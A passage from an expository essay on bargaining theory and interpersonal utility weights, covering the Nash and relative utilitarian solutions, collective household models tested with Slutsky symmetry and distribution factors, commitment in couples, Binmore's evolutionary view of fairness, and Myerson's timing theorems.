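2. Allow lotteries. By the two lottery conditions, the rule must now choose every point on the line between (10, 3) and (3, 10). At each of these points, Ann's and Ben's utilities add up to 13.
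3. The line passes through z, and every other outcome available from x, y, c and z lies below it. Remove everything that is not available from those four options. Each person's largest possible gain is still 10, so the rule must choose z.

Pivato (2007), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, derives the same solution differently. He imagines an arbitrator who ranks bargaining rules and who thinks that always giving the whole gain to Ann would be as good as always giving it to Ben. This assumption is close to the premise about dictatorships that Segal used for dividing goods, so someone who rejected Segal's premise has the same reason to reject Pivato's.

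### The weights behind the Nash solution

The Nash solution doesn't take any weights as inputs, but we can work out which weights would lead to the same outcome. Suppose we change an outcome slightly, so that Ann's utility changes by h₁ and Ben's by h₂. The product of their gains changes by approximately

(u₂ − d₂)h₁ + (u₁ − d₁)h₂.

Dividing by the product itself gives

h₁/(u₁ − d₁) + h₂/(u₂ − d₂).

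At the Nash outcome, no small feasible change can make this expression positive. If the feasible set is convex, a small step from the Nash outcome towards any other feasible point is also feasible. So no other feasible point has a higher weighted sum of utilities when the weights are 1/(u₁ − d₁) for Ann and 1/(u₂ − d₂) for Ben, both fixed at their values at the Nash outcome. Each of these implied weights is one over that person's gain, so whoever gains more has the smaller weight.

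The Nash outcome has the highest weighted total, as a utilitarian wants. It also gives both people equal weighted gains, as an egalitarian wants, because each person's gain multiplied by their implied weight is 1.

The converse also holds. Suppose some pair of weights makes an outcome best in both ways, and let k be each person's weighted gain at that outcome. At any other feasible outcome, the weighted gains add up to at most 2k. Two nonnegative numbers that add up to at most 2k have a product of at most k², so no other outcome has a larger product of gains.

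Matveenko, in *Bargaining Powers, a Surface of Weights, and Implementation*, traces weights of this kind to work by Harsanyi in 1963 and by the game theorist Lloyd Shapley a few years later. In *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, Shapley (1967) accepted an outcome as the value of a game only if some scaling of the utilities made it both equitable and efficient. According to Matveenko, Shapley compared the weights to exchange rates between currencies. Like market prices, the weights are determined as part of the solution, so an arbitrator can't look them up beforehand.

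The arbitrator may not find the Nash weights even by trial and error. Suppose the frontier is a quarter circle, u₁² + u₂² = 100, and she guesses weights of 1:2 for Ann and Ben. To equalise the weighted gains, she gives Ann twice as much as Ben. The slope of the frontier at that point implies weights of 2:1. If she switches to those, she has to give Ben twice as much as Ann, and the slope there implies 1:2 again. She never reaches the Nash outcome, which has weights of 1:1. Matveenko shows that the procedure settles down near the Nash outcome if we replace the squares with a power between 1 and 2.

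Brock (1980), in *The Problem of "Utility Weights" in Group Preference Aggregation*, asked how much relative weight a decision-maker should give to the interests of each party affected by a group decision. He distinguished hypothetical from operational interpersonal comparisons, developed a theory of how to combine the parties' preferences, and related its results to the bargaining theory of Nash and Harsanyi.

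According to the economist Rachmilevitch, Brock argued in 1979 that the Nash solution is egalitarian. When two people divide a pie, the Nash solution picks the division at which the utility a little more pie would add for each person, divided by the utility they already have, is the same for both. Rachmilevitch instead describes the solution as a middle position. With two parties, the Nash outcome always lies between the outcome with the highest unweighted total (z in the example with x, y, c and z) and the one with equal unweighted gains (c).

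With three parties, the Nash solution can give one of them more than either maximising the total or equalising gains would. Suppose a whole fund would be worth 12 to Ann, 6 to Ben and 1 to a third beneficiary, and the value to each is proportional to the share received. Maximising the total gives everything to Ann, so Ben gets nothing. Equalising gains gives each of them 0.8. The Nash solution divides the fund into thirds, which gives Ben 2.

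### Two frontiers

The implied weights change when the frontier does. For example, suppose two straight frontiers share a disagreement point at (0, 0). On frontier A, Ann and Ben can have any utilities that add up to 10. Frontier B is the same, except that Ann's favourite outcome is worth 40 to her instead of 10.

| | Frontier A | Frontier B |
|---|---|---|
| Equation | u₁ + u₂ = 10 | u₁/40 + u₂/10 = 1 |
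| Nash outcome | (5, 5) | (20, 5) |
| Product of gains | 25 | 100 |
| Implied weights | 1/5 and 1/5, or 1:1 | 1/20 and 1/5, or 1:4 |

On B, Ben's utility is 10 − u₁/4, so the product is u₁(10 − u₁/4), which is largest when u₁ = 20 and Ben's utility is 5. With weights of 1:4, Ann's weighted gain (20 × 1) equals Ben's (5 × 4).

Ann's preferences between lotteries show that her unit of utility is the same on both frontiers. She is indifferent between her favourite outcome on A for certain and a one-in-four chance of her favourite outcome on B. Ben's stake has not changed. Yet the arbitrator acts as if one unit for Ann matters as much as one for Ben on A, but only a quarter as much on B. An arbitrator who expects to face both frontiers could leave both people better off on average by favouring Ben on A and Ann on B.

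The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also selects (5, 5) and (20, 5), which give each person half of their largest possible gain. The relative utilitarian solution ranks all efficient outcomes on each frontier equally, because each has a rescaled total of 1, so giving Ben everything ties with an even split.

The weighted sum with Nash's implied weights has the same limitation. On B, u₁ + 4u₂ equals 40 everywhere on the frontier, so the weights alone don't explain why the arbitrator chose (20, 5). When a frontier is straight, every efficient outcome that gives something to both people implies the same weights, however unequal it is.

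### A stable objective with moving weights

As long as the disagreement point stays the same, an arbitrator who uses the Nash solution maximises the same function, u₁ × u₂, on both frontiers, so she isn't changing her mind about how much Ann and Ben matter. She ranks (20, 5) above (5, 5) whatever else is available. The Nash solution satisfies contraction consistency because an outcome with the largest product on a menu still has the largest product after we remove other options.

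The implied weights measure how the product responds to small changes, which depends on the starting point. At (5, 5), another unit for either Ann or Ben adds 5 to the product. At (20, 5), another unit for Ann adds 5 and another for Ben adds 20. Similarly, a shopper with a lot of bread and little cheese will give up more bread for a slice of cheese than she would if she had less bread, even though her tastes are the same.

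Matveenko describes a process in which the parties first establish the pairs of weights an arbitrator may use. This set depends on the parties' bargaining power and stays the same for every bargain. For each bargain, the arbitrator picks a pair from the set and an outcome that together make the smaller weighted gain as large as possible. If the parties are equally powerful, the set can consist of all pairs whose product is 1. The arbitrator then uses weights of 1 and 1 on frontier A but 1/2 and 2 on frontier B, and selects the Nash outcome both times.

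The Nash product also avoids the impossibility result for rules based on preferences alone, which relied on menus with only two options. The Nash arbitrator always has a third outcome, the disagreement point, from which she measures every gain. If the disagreement point is not on the menu, she violates Arrow independence. She also gives it a special status, so someone has to specify what would happen without an agreement.

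Peitler distinguishes two standards for a rational bargaining rule. Several earlier writers asked whether a single ranking of utility pairs could explain the rule's choices from every feasible set. The Nash solution meets this standard, but the relative utilitarian solution doesn't, since it selects z over c when y is available and c over z when y is not. Peitler asks instead whether the choices from each feasible set could come from expected-utility preferences, which may differ from set to set. The relative utilitarian solution meets this second standard. The Nash solution does not, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution meets neither standard.

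A rule can meet both standards if the units of utility are meaningful. Peitler shows that if we drop the requirement to ignore units and restore full contraction consistency, his other conditions single out the rule that adds up utilities without rescaling them. In his example, two people would pay $100 and $50 for the same item. If these amounts are the right measure of what is at stake, the first person should get it. But a rule that ignores units has to treat this case the same as one in which both would pay $50.

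### One item and a coin toss

Peitler uses an indivisible item to show why the Nash solution conflicts with expected utility. Suppose the trust owns a clock, which is worth 1 to whoever gets it and 0 to the other person. If Ann and Ben can't agree, neither gets it. Giving the clock to Ann produces gains of 1 and 0, whose product is 0, and so does giving it to Ben. A coin toss gives each an expected gain of 1/2, and the product is 1/4. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions therefore both select the toss over either of its possible results.

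An arbitrator with expected-utility preferences can't rank the toss above both of its results, because her utility for the toss is the average of her utilities for the two results.

The Nash arbitrator violates independence, the condition about mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery. Giving Ann the clock is equivalent to a coin toss that Ann wins on both heads and tails. A fair toss differs only on tails, when Ben gets the clock. The arbitrator prefers the fair toss to giving Ann the clock, so independence implies that the arbitrator would rather give the clock to Ben than to Ann. But the arbitrator also prefers the fair toss to giving Ben the clock, which implies the reverse. Peitler and Schlag use this argument to prove that no ranking that satisfies the expected-utility conditions can produce the choices of either solution.

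Defenders of the toss reply, as Diamond did to Harsanyi, that this counts against independence, because an equal chance is the fairest treatment available when only one person can have the clock.

Peitler thinks the toss appeals to us partly for reasons we should set aside. People may care about the procedure. Ben may mind losing less, and Ann may enjoy the clock more, if he had a fair chance. In that case a public toss is better for both than a secret one, and an arbitrator with expected-utility preferences can prefer it. We might also want a toss simply to break a tie, which is compatible with being indifferent between the two results. Or we might worry that the arbitrator secretly favours Ann.

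To remove all these reasons, Peitler imagines people who care only about who ends up with the clock, and an unbiased arbitrator who doesn't know which person is which. The only available randomising device destroys the clock with some probability, and otherwise gives each person an equal chance of getting it. Under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, the arbitrator should use the device as long as there is any chance that the clock survives. Even if the device destroys the clock 99% of the time, each person has a 0.5% chance of getting it, so the product of their gains is still more than 0. Under the relative utilitarian solution, the arbitrator should never use a device that might destroy the clock.

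This is a strong argument against the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, but a weaker one against coin tosses. An arbitrator could maximise the sum of the square roots of Ann's and Ben's expected gains. She would also prefer a coin toss that didn't put the clock at risk to either of its results, and so would violate independence. But she would use the device that might destroy the clock only if the probability of destroying it was below one half. Someone who values equal chances can therefore limit how much she would give up for them.

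Peitler also argues that fairness requires equal consideration, not necessarily equal expected outcomes. In support, he cites the American Arbitration Association's statement that its arbitrators decide clearly in favour of one party in over 94.5% of cases. But many of those disputes presumably concern who is legally in the right, and an arbitrator who finds one side's case stronger has no reason to toss a coin. The figure is little help in deciding what to do when two people have equally good claims to a clock.

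### Three ways to model bargaining power

So far Ann and Ben have been equally strong. Economists represent an advantage for one of them in three main ways, which lead to different outcomes.

Suppose Ann would get 4 without an agreement, perhaps because she has another source of income, while Ben would still get 0. On frontier A, the arbitrator now maximises (u₁ − 4)u₂, which gives (7, 3). Each gains 3 compared with having no agreement, so the implied weights are still 1:1. Ann does better because the arbitrator measures her gain from a higher starting point.

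Alternatively, Ann might have the same fallback as Ben but be a better negotiator. In the 1970s, Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, and later Kalai, represented such differences by adding exponents to the Nash product. The arbitrator maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^b₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^b₂,

where b₁ and b₂ measure Ann's and Ben's bargaining power. On frontier A, with both fallbacks at 0, the two people divide the 10 units in proportion to their exponents. Exponents of 7 and 3 give (7, 3) again.

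Matveenko proves that with unequal exponents, no single pair of weights makes the outcome both utilitarian and egalitarian. The weights that equalise the gains are one over each person's gain, which at (7, 3) is a ratio of 3:7. Multiplying these weights by the exponents gives the weights that maximise the total, in a ratio of 1:1. Ann's greater power therefore gives her a lower weight in the egalitarian calculation, because she already has more.

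The third possibility is to give Ann a larger weight in a sum. Peitler does this by multiplying the rescaled gains in the relative utilitarian solution by fixed weights. On frontier A, Ann gets all 10 units if her weight is even slightly larger than Ben's. With equal weights, every efficient outcome ties, so no weights single out (7, 3). The effect is more gradual on a curved frontier. On the quarter circle, equal weights give each person about 7.1, and weights of 7:3 give Ann about 9.2 and Ben about 3.9.

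Dropping the symmetry condition from Peitler's theorem does not by itself produce fixed weights. A rule could weight the parties equally and settle every tie in Ann's favour. Suppose the arbitrator can give a dollar to Ann, give it to Ben, or invest it in a venture that is certain to pay Ben a dollar and might also pay Ann one. If the venture has no chance of paying Ann, all the options tie and the rule gives her the dollar. If it has a one-in-a-million chance of paying her, its total is slightly higher, so the rule selects it and Ann almost certainly gets nothing. Peitler excludes such jumps with a continuity condition, and adds a form of independence to keep the trade-off between the parties constant.

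The first two ways of modelling Ann's advantage produce the same outcome on frontier A, but they come apart on frontier B:

| Ann's advantage | Frontier A | Frontier B |
|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 5) | (20, 5) |
| A fallback of 4 | (7, 3) | (22, 4.5) |
| Exponents of 7 and 3 | (7, 3) | (28, 3) |
| Weights of 7 and 3 | (10, 0) | (40, 0) |

A fallback of 4 matters less when Ann could gain up to 40, but the exponents give her 70% of her largest possible gain on both frontiers. Someone who knows only that Ann got 7 and Ben got 3 can't tell whether her advantage came from her fallback or from the exponents, or predict how they would divide a larger amount.

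If the exponents and fallbacks stay fixed, the arbitrator ranks outcomes the same way on every menu, even though the implied weights change. But changing Ann's fallback, which is what she gets if she and Ben fail to agree, changes the ranking. When both fallbacks are 0, the arbitrator prefers (5, 5) to (7, 3), because the products are 25 and 21. When Ann's fallback rises to 4, the products become 5 and 9, so the arbitrator prefers (7, 3), even though Ann's and Ben's own preferences and the two outcomes are the same.

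## When bargaining power moves with circumstances

A change in divorce law can improve Ann's fallback, just as another source of income can. Married couples are therefore a good group for testing whether a group's weights change with its circumstances, and economists have tested this on couples more than on any other group.

Suppose Ann and Ben are married and share a budget. Under the collective model of the household, which the economist Pierre-André Chiappori developed from 1988, they buy whatever maximises

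μ × (Ann's utility) + (Ben's utility)

within that budget. Ben's weight is set at 1, so μ is Ann's weight relative to his. Browning, Chiappori and Weiss (2010), in *The Economics of the Family*, let μ depend on prices, on the couple's income and on what they call distribution factors. These are variables that affect how the couple decide but not what they like or can afford, such as divorce law, the local ratio of men to women, or which spouse receives a state benefit. The model assumes that the couple's choices are efficient but not that they bargain in any particular way, so it covers the Nash solution and the different ways of modelling bargaining power.

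If μ never changes, the couple behave like one person with one utility function. Economists call this the unitary model, and for decades they applied it to households without much discussion. They test it by looking for behaviour that such a person would not show.

### How one person responds to prices

Suppose the couple buys wine, books and food. Ann spends half her money on wine and half on food, and Ben spends half his on books and half on food. They have $100, every price is $1, and μ is 1, so each gets $50. Together they buy 25 units of wine, 25 of books and 50 of food.

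Now suppose the price of food rises by one cent and the couple gets another 50 cents, just enough to buy what they bought before. With μ constant, they spend a quarter of their budget on wine, so they buy 0.125 more units of wine. If the price of wine rises by one cent instead, they need 25 cents in compensation. They spend half of that on food, so they buy 0.125 more units of food, which equals the increase in wine in the first case.

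A Slutsky matrix is a table of these compensated responses, with a row for each good and a column for each price. For a single decision-maker it is always symmetric, meaning that the demand for wine responds to the price of food exactly as the demand for food responds to the price of wine. Suppose someone wants to stay equally satisfied as cheaply as possible while the prices of wine and food each rise by a cent, one after the other. Each rise costs her a cent for every unit she is buying. After the first rise she switches partly to the other good, so when the price of that good rises too, she pays an extra cent for each unit she has added. The final prices are the same in either order, so the total extra cost must be too. She must therefore add as much food when wine goes up first as she adds wine when food goes up first.

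### What a moving weight adds

Suppose Ann earns less than Ben, so expensive food would make it harder for her to live alone. Whenever the price of food rises by 1% relative to the couple's budget, her share of the budget falls by 0.4 percentage points. After the one-cent rise in the price of food and the 50 cents of compensation, food costs 1% more and the budget is 0.5% larger, so Ann's share falls by about 0.2 points. That moves 20 cents from her to Ben, and she would have spent 10 of them on wine. The couple now buy only 0.025 more units of wine instead of 0.125. The matrix is no longer symmetric, because they still buy 0.125 more units of food when wine becomes more expensive. Ann and Ben both spend half their money on food, so moving money between them doesn't change how much food they buy.

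Browning and colleagues derive the general result. Let qᵢ be the quantity of good i, pⱼ the price of good j, and x the budget.

1. For any fixed μ, the couple are a single decision-maker. Their compensated responses, σᵢⱼ = ∂qᵢ/∂pⱼ + qⱼ(∂qᵢ/∂x), therefore form a symmetric matrix, Σ.
2. In reality, a change in pⱼ may also change μ. This adds (∂qᵢ/∂μ)(∂μ/∂pⱼ) to the response of qᵢ. A change in x likewise adds (∂qᵢ/∂μ)(∂μ/∂x).
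3. The compensated response we observe is therefore sᵢⱼ = σᵢⱼ + (∂qᵢ/∂μ) × (∂μ/∂pⱼ + qⱼ ∂μ/∂x).
4. In the added term, the first factor depends only on the good and the second only on the price. So in the matrix of added terms, every row is a multiple of the same row. Mathematicians say that such a matrix has a rank of at most one.

If μ is constant, the second factor is zero and the added matrix disappears. It also disappears if Ann and Ben have the same preferences, because shifting weight between them then changes nothing they buy. In our example, the two matrices are as follows, in units bought per dollar of price increase:

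| | Fixed μ: wine price | Fixed μ: book price | Fixed μ: food price | Added: wine price | Added: book price | Added: food price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | −18.75 | 6.25 | 12.5 | 5 | 5 | −10 |
| Books | 6.25 | −18.75 | 12.5 | −5 | −5 | 10 |
| Food | 12.5 | 12.5 | −25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The added matrix is this simple because changing μ can only move the couple along their Pareto frontier, which for two people is a curve, however many goods they buy. With T people there are T − 1 relative weights, and each can add a matrix of rank one, so the total has rank at most T − 1. The smallest number of people who could be making the decisions is therefore the rank plus one. If a couple with a teenager have an added matrix of rank two, the teenager presumably has a say. The condition is useless when there are at least as many people as goods, because any matrix then satisfies it.

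Weights can change without destroying symmetry. If a couple use the Nash solution and their fallbacks (what each would get without an agreement) never change, their implied weights move but their objective stays fixed, so the observed matrix is symmetric. It becomes asymmetric when prices alter the objective, for instance by changing someone's fallback. Bourguignon, Browning and Chiappori (2006) say in *Efficient Intra-household Allocations and Distribution Factors* that a household using the Nash solution is not unitary because fallbacks typically vary with prices, income and distribution factors. So a couple who fail the symmetry test have no fixed objective, whether a weighted sum or a product.

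### Couples and single people in Canada

Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, tested these conditions on a series of Canadian household spending surveys. They fitted the same flexible set of demand equations to single women, single men and couples without children. They did not reject symmetry for either group of single people, but strongly rejected it for couples. They also rejected income pooling, the hypothesis that a couple's purchases depend on their total income but not on who earns it. They could not reject any of the collective model's conditions for couples, including the condition that the added matrix has a rank of at most one.

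The comparison with single people matters because household data often violate symmetry for reasons unrelated to bargaining, such as equations of the wrong form or badly grouped goods. These mistakes should affect the results for single people too.

To test the rank condition, we subtract the observed matrix's transpose (the same matrix with rows and columns swapped) from the matrix itself. This removes the symmetric part, and if the added matrix has a rank of at most one, the remainder has a rank of at most two. With four goods or fewer, the remainder has a rank of at most two for any household because of the way budgets add up, so the test needs at least five goods.

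Later studies that Browning and colleagues review had similar results. Kapan used Turkish data from a period of high inflation, when relative prices changed a lot. He rejected the unitary model for most couples but not for traditional rural households, which seem to behave as if one person decides. He and Dauphin's team both found that children over 16 influence what the household buys.

### Who receives the money

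Distribution factors allow a simpler test, because under the unitary model they should have no effect. In April 1977 the United Kingdom replaced a child tax allowance, which had mostly benefited fathers, with a payment made directly to mothers. The payment was worth about 8% of a man's earnings for a family with two children. Lundberg and colleagues found that spending on women's and children's clothing then rose relative to spending on men's. Hotchkiss objected that childless women also seemed to be spending more on clothes at the time, but Browning and colleagues find Ward-Batts's rebuttal convincing. In South Africa, Duflo studied the extension of the state pension to much of the black population. Pensions paid to grandmothers greatly improved the health of girls in the family, while the same amount paid to grandfathers had no significant effect.

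Reforms like these are better evidence than a simple comparison of couples by the wife's earnings. Women who earn more may also have different tastes, so a link between their earnings and what the couple buys may have nothing to do with bargaining power.

If several distribution factors matter, they should all work through μ. If a change in divorce law raises spending on wine twice as much as a change in the local ratio of men to women does, it must also have twice the effect on every other good, including goods on which spending falls. Chiappori, Fortin and Lacroix tested this proportionality on the hours worked by American couples without children, using data from 1988, and did not reject it. They scored how far divorce law favours women on a four-point scale, and estimated that a one-point rise led husbands to transfer about $4,300 more a year to their wives. Divorce law had no significant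 effect on the hours of single people.

Other estimates suggest that power moves less. In Canadian data on clothing, raising the wife's share of the couple's earnings from 25% to 75% raised her share of spending by only 2.3 percentage points. In Denmark, where couples recorded whom each purchase was for, the average wife received about half, but in nearly half of couples one spouse received at least twice as much as the other. Distribution factors explained only some of this variation, so the weights evidently differ a lot between couples for reasons that economists have mostly not identified.

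### What purchases cannot reveal

The evidence against a fixed objective is stronger than the evidence for the collective model. Browning and colleagues suspect that journals are reluctant to publish studies in which distribution factors have no effect, but they still consider the case against the unitary model overwhelming. Showing that couples are efficient is harder, because inefficient couples can behave in much the same way. Lechene and Preston (2000), in *Departures from Slutsky Symmetry in Noncooperative Household Demand Models*, consider couples who don't cooperate. Each spouse spends their own income, partly on shared goods such as heating, and takes the other's spending as given. If both contribute to every shared good, the departure from symmetry has rank at most two, and rank one if their preferences are identical. So the Canadian test supports efficiency only if it could have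 distinguished rank one from rank two.

Without price changes, the test has even less power. Chiappori and Naidoo prove in *The Engel Curves of Noncooperative Households* that any spending pattern that fits a non-cooperative couple then also fits the collective model, though the reverse is not true. Evidence of inefficiency has come instead from household production, where Udry found in 1996 that households were not making the best use of their resources.

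We also learn little about the size of μ from the purchases. If we add a small amount to Ann's utility that depends only on how warm the house is, and subtract μ times that amount from Ben's, the weighted sum stays the same and so does everything the couple buy. When μ is constant, the couple's objective can be divided into two utility functions and a weight in endless ways, so passing the symmetry test reveals nothing about whose utility counts for more. Economists can learn more about each spouse when the weight changes.

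The purchases also don't fix a scale for utility, because they involve no lotteries. A couple who maximise the product of their utilities also maximise the sum of the logarithms, so they buy the same things under either description. The weights change with the feasible options if we use the utilities that match the couple's choices between lotteries, but stay at 1:1 if we use the logarithms.

Economists sometimes try to fill this gap by assuming that people have the same preferences before and after marriage. Using this assumption, one study of Canadian couples estimated the wife's share of spending at 65%, well above other estimates. Hubner (2026), in *It's complicated*, tests the assumption by checking whether couples' choices could be explained if each spouse had the preferences of some single person. Because people who marry may differ from those who don't, he compares the distribution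 of preferences in each group. He rejects the assumption in Dutch, Russian and Spanish data. This casts doubt on estimates like the 65%, but less on the Canadian symmetry test, which used single people only to check the method and did not require them to have the same tastes as couples.

μ measures whose preferences prevail. If Ann's share rises after a divorce reform, this shows that the reform gave her more power, not that her gains now matter more. Someone who agrees with Harsanyi that weights should represent facts about wellbeing can accept all these findings and conclude that many couples use the wrong weights.

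### Whether couples keep their promises

Ann and Ben might foresee that their fortunes will change and agree on a weight in advance. Economists distinguish three cases, which *Commitment and the Dynamics of Household Labor Supply* (Theloudis, Velilla and colleagues, 2023) sets out in a two-period model. Suppose the couple have $100 to share each year and start with equal weights. Suppose also that each person's utility is the logarithm of what they consume, so their share of the money equals their share of the total weight. In the first year, Ann gets a job offer that would let her live as well on her own as she would with $60 a year in the marriage.

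With full commitment, the weights stay at 1:1 and Ann still gets $50 in both years, whatever offers she has. With limited commitment, the couple keep to their agreement until one of them would be better off leaving. The job offer now makes leaving better for Ann, so her weight rises just enough to keep her in the marriage. The new ratio is 3:2, which gives her $60. She gets $60 in the second year too, even if the offer has gone by then, because the new weights stay in force until someone again has reason to leave. If the offer had been worth only $45 a year to her, the weights would have stayed at 1:1. With no commitment, the couple bargain afresh each year. Even the $45 offer could strengthen Ann's position, but last year's offer would have no effect on this year's shares.

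Earlier tests could only partly separate full, limited and no commitment. In *Household Intertemporal Behaviour*, Mazzocco (2007) compared a model in which couples keep to an efficient plan made in advance with one in which they cannot commit to it. Mazzocco, and later Lise and Yamada (2019), rejected full commitment because current news affected how couples shared resources. As Theloudis and colleagues point out, that happens under both limited commitment and no commitment. Their test adds past news, which should matter only under limited commitment.

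One test of commitment used the wages and working hours of married couples in a long-running American survey, over about two decades. When someone's wage rose unexpectedly, that person tended to work less and their spouse more, after allowing for the usual effects of wages on work. Wage changes from several periods earlier had the same effect. The results are inconsistent with both full commitment and no commitment, but fit limited commitment well. Couples differed widely, though, and many showed no sign of renegotiating. *Commitment and the dynamics of household labor supply* (2026) applies such tests to European data. It likewise treats a couple's past weight as the measure of their bargaining power as long as neither partner would do better outside the household.

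For many couples, then, the weights seem to stay fixed until one spouse would rather leave. Ordinary changes in what the couple can afford do not shift them, and when they do shift, they do not automatically shift back. One limit of the method is that it does not apply if spouses hide information from each other. Another is that Theloudis and colleagues assume that couples can make partial commitments but do not explain what makes couples keep them.

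### Binmore on the standards of a whole society

The game theorist Ken Binmore believes something similar happens to whole societies. In *Natural Justice* (2005) and earlier books, he argues that norms of fairness evolved because they help people agree quickly on one of the many ways they could live together. People apply such a norm by putting themselves in the place of Harsanyi's impartial observer. Harsanyi hoped to base the observer's comparisons between people on psychological laws, but Binmore thinks people absorb these comparisons from their culture.

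In the short run, Binmore takes these standards of comparison as given. When a new opportunity arises, people share it using the weights they already have. Over a longer period, culture adapts as people imitate those who do well, and standards that give the powerful less than they could get by bargaining tend to become less common. Binmore concludes that the weights eventually settle where the fair outcome is the same as the Nash bargaining outcome, so fairness no longer affects who gets what. Fairness matters again when circumstances change and people apply the old weights to a new set of options.

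The straight frontiers A and B from the discussion of the Nash solution illustrate this. Ann's favourite outcome is worth 10 to her on A and 40 on B, and Ben's is worth 10 to him on both. Where no outside authority can enforce an agreement, Binmore expects people to equalise their weighted gains. After a long time on A, the weights are 1:1 and each person gets 5. When B replaces A, the old weights give (8, 8), although the Nash outcome is (20, 5). The weights then drift towards 1:4, which moves the outcome towards (20, 5) and lowers Ben's gain from 8 to 5. If A then returned, the 1:4 weights would at first give (8, 2), so Ann would keep part of her advantage after the reason for it had gone, as she did after losing the job offer.

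Where an authority can enforce agreements, Binmore expects people to maximise the weighted sum instead. The same drift then favours Ben. With weights of 1:1, Ann would get everything on B, (40, 0). At 1:4, all the efficient outcomes tie, so (20, 5) becomes acceptable.

The theory is hard to test. For any outcome in which both people gain something, some pair of weights makes their weighted gains equal, so a historian could explain almost any sequence of events by a suitable drift in the weights. For the theory to rule anything out, we would need to measure a society's standards separately from its outcomes and know how long the short run lasts. The studies of couples are the nearest thing to evidence, and they support the theory only loosely. They show weights that hold for a while and follow power when they change, but a wife with a better offer can renegotiate at once, without waiting for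 her culture to change.

It is also unclear which weights a society should settle on if it faces many kinds of choice. The Nash outcome requires weights of 1:1 on frontier A and 1:4 on frontier B, so people who meet both in the same week and apply one standard cannot reach it on each. They would need a separate standard for each kind of situation, and the more finely they divide situations, the closer they come to having no fixed weights.

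Many philosophers will object more strongly that the theory limits moral criticism. If a law leaves wives with nothing after a divorce, they have little bargaining power, and on Binmore's account the society's idea of a fair marriage will eventually reflect that. Reformers could not then condemn the result by the society's own standards. Binmore accepts this because he regards fairness as a product of evolution and denies that there is any higher standard. If the weights should instead reflect how much people actually gain and lose, this drift in standards is a reason to write them down before the balance of power changes.

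## Deciding case by case or once in advance

Suppose a coin toss will decide whether Ann and Ben bargain over frontier A or frontier B. On frontier A, their utilities can add up to at most 10. On frontier B, Ann's favourite outcome is worth 40 to her instead of 10. Each gets 0 without an agreement. They can wait for the toss and let an arbitrator apply the Nash solution to whichever frontier comes up, or they can agree now on what to do in each case.

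If they wait, they get (5, 5) on A and (20, 5) on B, so Ann expects 12.5 and Ben 5. But they could agree now that Ben gets everything on A, and that Ann gets 32 and Ben gets 2 on B. Ann would then expect 16 and Ben 6, so both prefer this plan to waiting.

The gain comes from the difference in exchange rates between A and B. For each unit Ben gives up, Ann gains one unit on A but four on B, so it is wasteful to give Ann anything on A while Ben still has something to give up on B. An arbitrator who looks at one frontier at a time cannot trade Ann's gains on A for larger gains on B.

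She can make it if she applies the Nash solution once, before the toss, to all the pairs of expected utilities that a plan could produce. The frontier of this set starts at (0, 10), where Ben gets everything in both cases. It runs in a straight line to (20, 5), where Ben gets everything on A and Ann gets everything on B, and then more steeply down to (25, 0), where Ann gets everything in both cases. On the first segment Ben expects 10 − u₁/4, so the product of expected gains rises until u₁ reaches 20. On the second he expects 25 − u₁, and the product falls. The Nash outcome is therefore the corner, (20, 5).

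| Plan | On A | On B | Expected utilities | Fixed weights that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, case by case | (5, 5) | (20, 5) | (12.5, 5) | None |
| The plan that both prefer to waiting | (0, 10) | (32, 2) | (16, 6) | 1:4 |
| Nash, once in advance | (0, 10) | (40, 0) | (20, 5) | 1:4 to 1:1 |

Maximizing a weighted sum gives Ben everything on A if his weight is larger than Ann's, and gives Ann everything on B if her weight is more than a quarter of his. Any ratio of Ann's weight to Ben's between 1:4 and 1:1 therefore leads to (20, 5). The plan worth (16, 6) fits only 1:4, where all the efficient outcomes on B tie. The case-by-case plan needs 1:1 on A and 1:4 on B, so no single pair of weights fits it.

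Ben expects 5 whether the arbitrator applies the Nash solution before or after the toss, so only Ann benefits from applying it early. To give Ben a reason to agree, she would have to offer an outcome closer to (16, 6).

### Why an efficient plan needs one pair of weights

The same connection holds for any number of possible cases, provided the attainable utilities in each case form a convex set. Suppose a plan is efficient in advance, meaning that no other plan gives one person a higher expected utility without giving the other a lower one. The set of attainable expected utilities is also convex, so some pair of weights makes this plan's expected total the highest available. If some outcome on B had a higher weighted total than the plan's outcome there, Ann and Ben could switch to it on B and change nothing else. That would raise the expected total, which is impossible because the plan's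 total is already the highest available. So the plan's outcome on B must be best under those weights, and the same argument applies to every other case.

Conversely, a decision-maker who uses the same positive weights in every case always ends up with an efficient plan. Any plan that was better for one person and no worse for the other would have a higher expected weighted total, so it would have a higher weighted total in at least one case. That is impossible, because she chose the option with the highest weighted total in every case.

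A series of decisions works like a set of possible decisions if utilities can be added across the series. If Ann and Ben face A on Monday and B on Tuesday, their total utilities are (25, 10) when they apply the Nash solution each day and (32, 12) under the other plan. But utilities can't always be added. The first volume of a family diary may be worth little to Ben unless he also gets the second, and then a trustee has to consider the two volumes together.

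The decisions may also belong to different people. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) considers players who each choose their own actions but give weight to one another's preferences. If the effects of their actions are additive, the players reach an efficient outcome only if they all maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities. Similarly, if one trustee handled A and another handled B, and each applied the Nash solution, neither could find a mistake by looking only at her own case.

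None of this determines which weights to use. Ann and Ben could choose the weights by bargaining once over the averaged set before the toss. The weights would then stay the same after the toss, but they would depend on how likely Ann and Ben thought B was beforehand. If B had a 10% chance, the Nash solution to the averaged set would be (6.5, 6.5), which fits weights of 1:1. If B had a 90% chance, it would be (20, 5), which fits weights of 1:4.

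### Myerson's theorems

In *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* (1981), the economist Roger Myerson turns the timing of the decision into a formal condition. He considers rules that select an outcome from any convex and comprehensive set of attainable utilities. A set is comprehensive if, whenever people can have certain utilities, they can also have lower ones.

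Let F(S) be the outcome that a rule selects from the set S. If people will face S with probability p and T otherwise, let pS + (1 − p)T be the set of expected utilities that their plans can produce. A rule is linear if, for all such sets and probabilities,

F(pS + (1 − p)T) = pF(S) + (1 − p)F(T).

The decision-maker can apply the rule once, before anyone knows which set of options will be feasible, or wait and apply it to the set that arises. Under a linear rule, each person's expected utility is the same either way, so nobody has a reason to care when she decides. Pivato calls this property "time independence".

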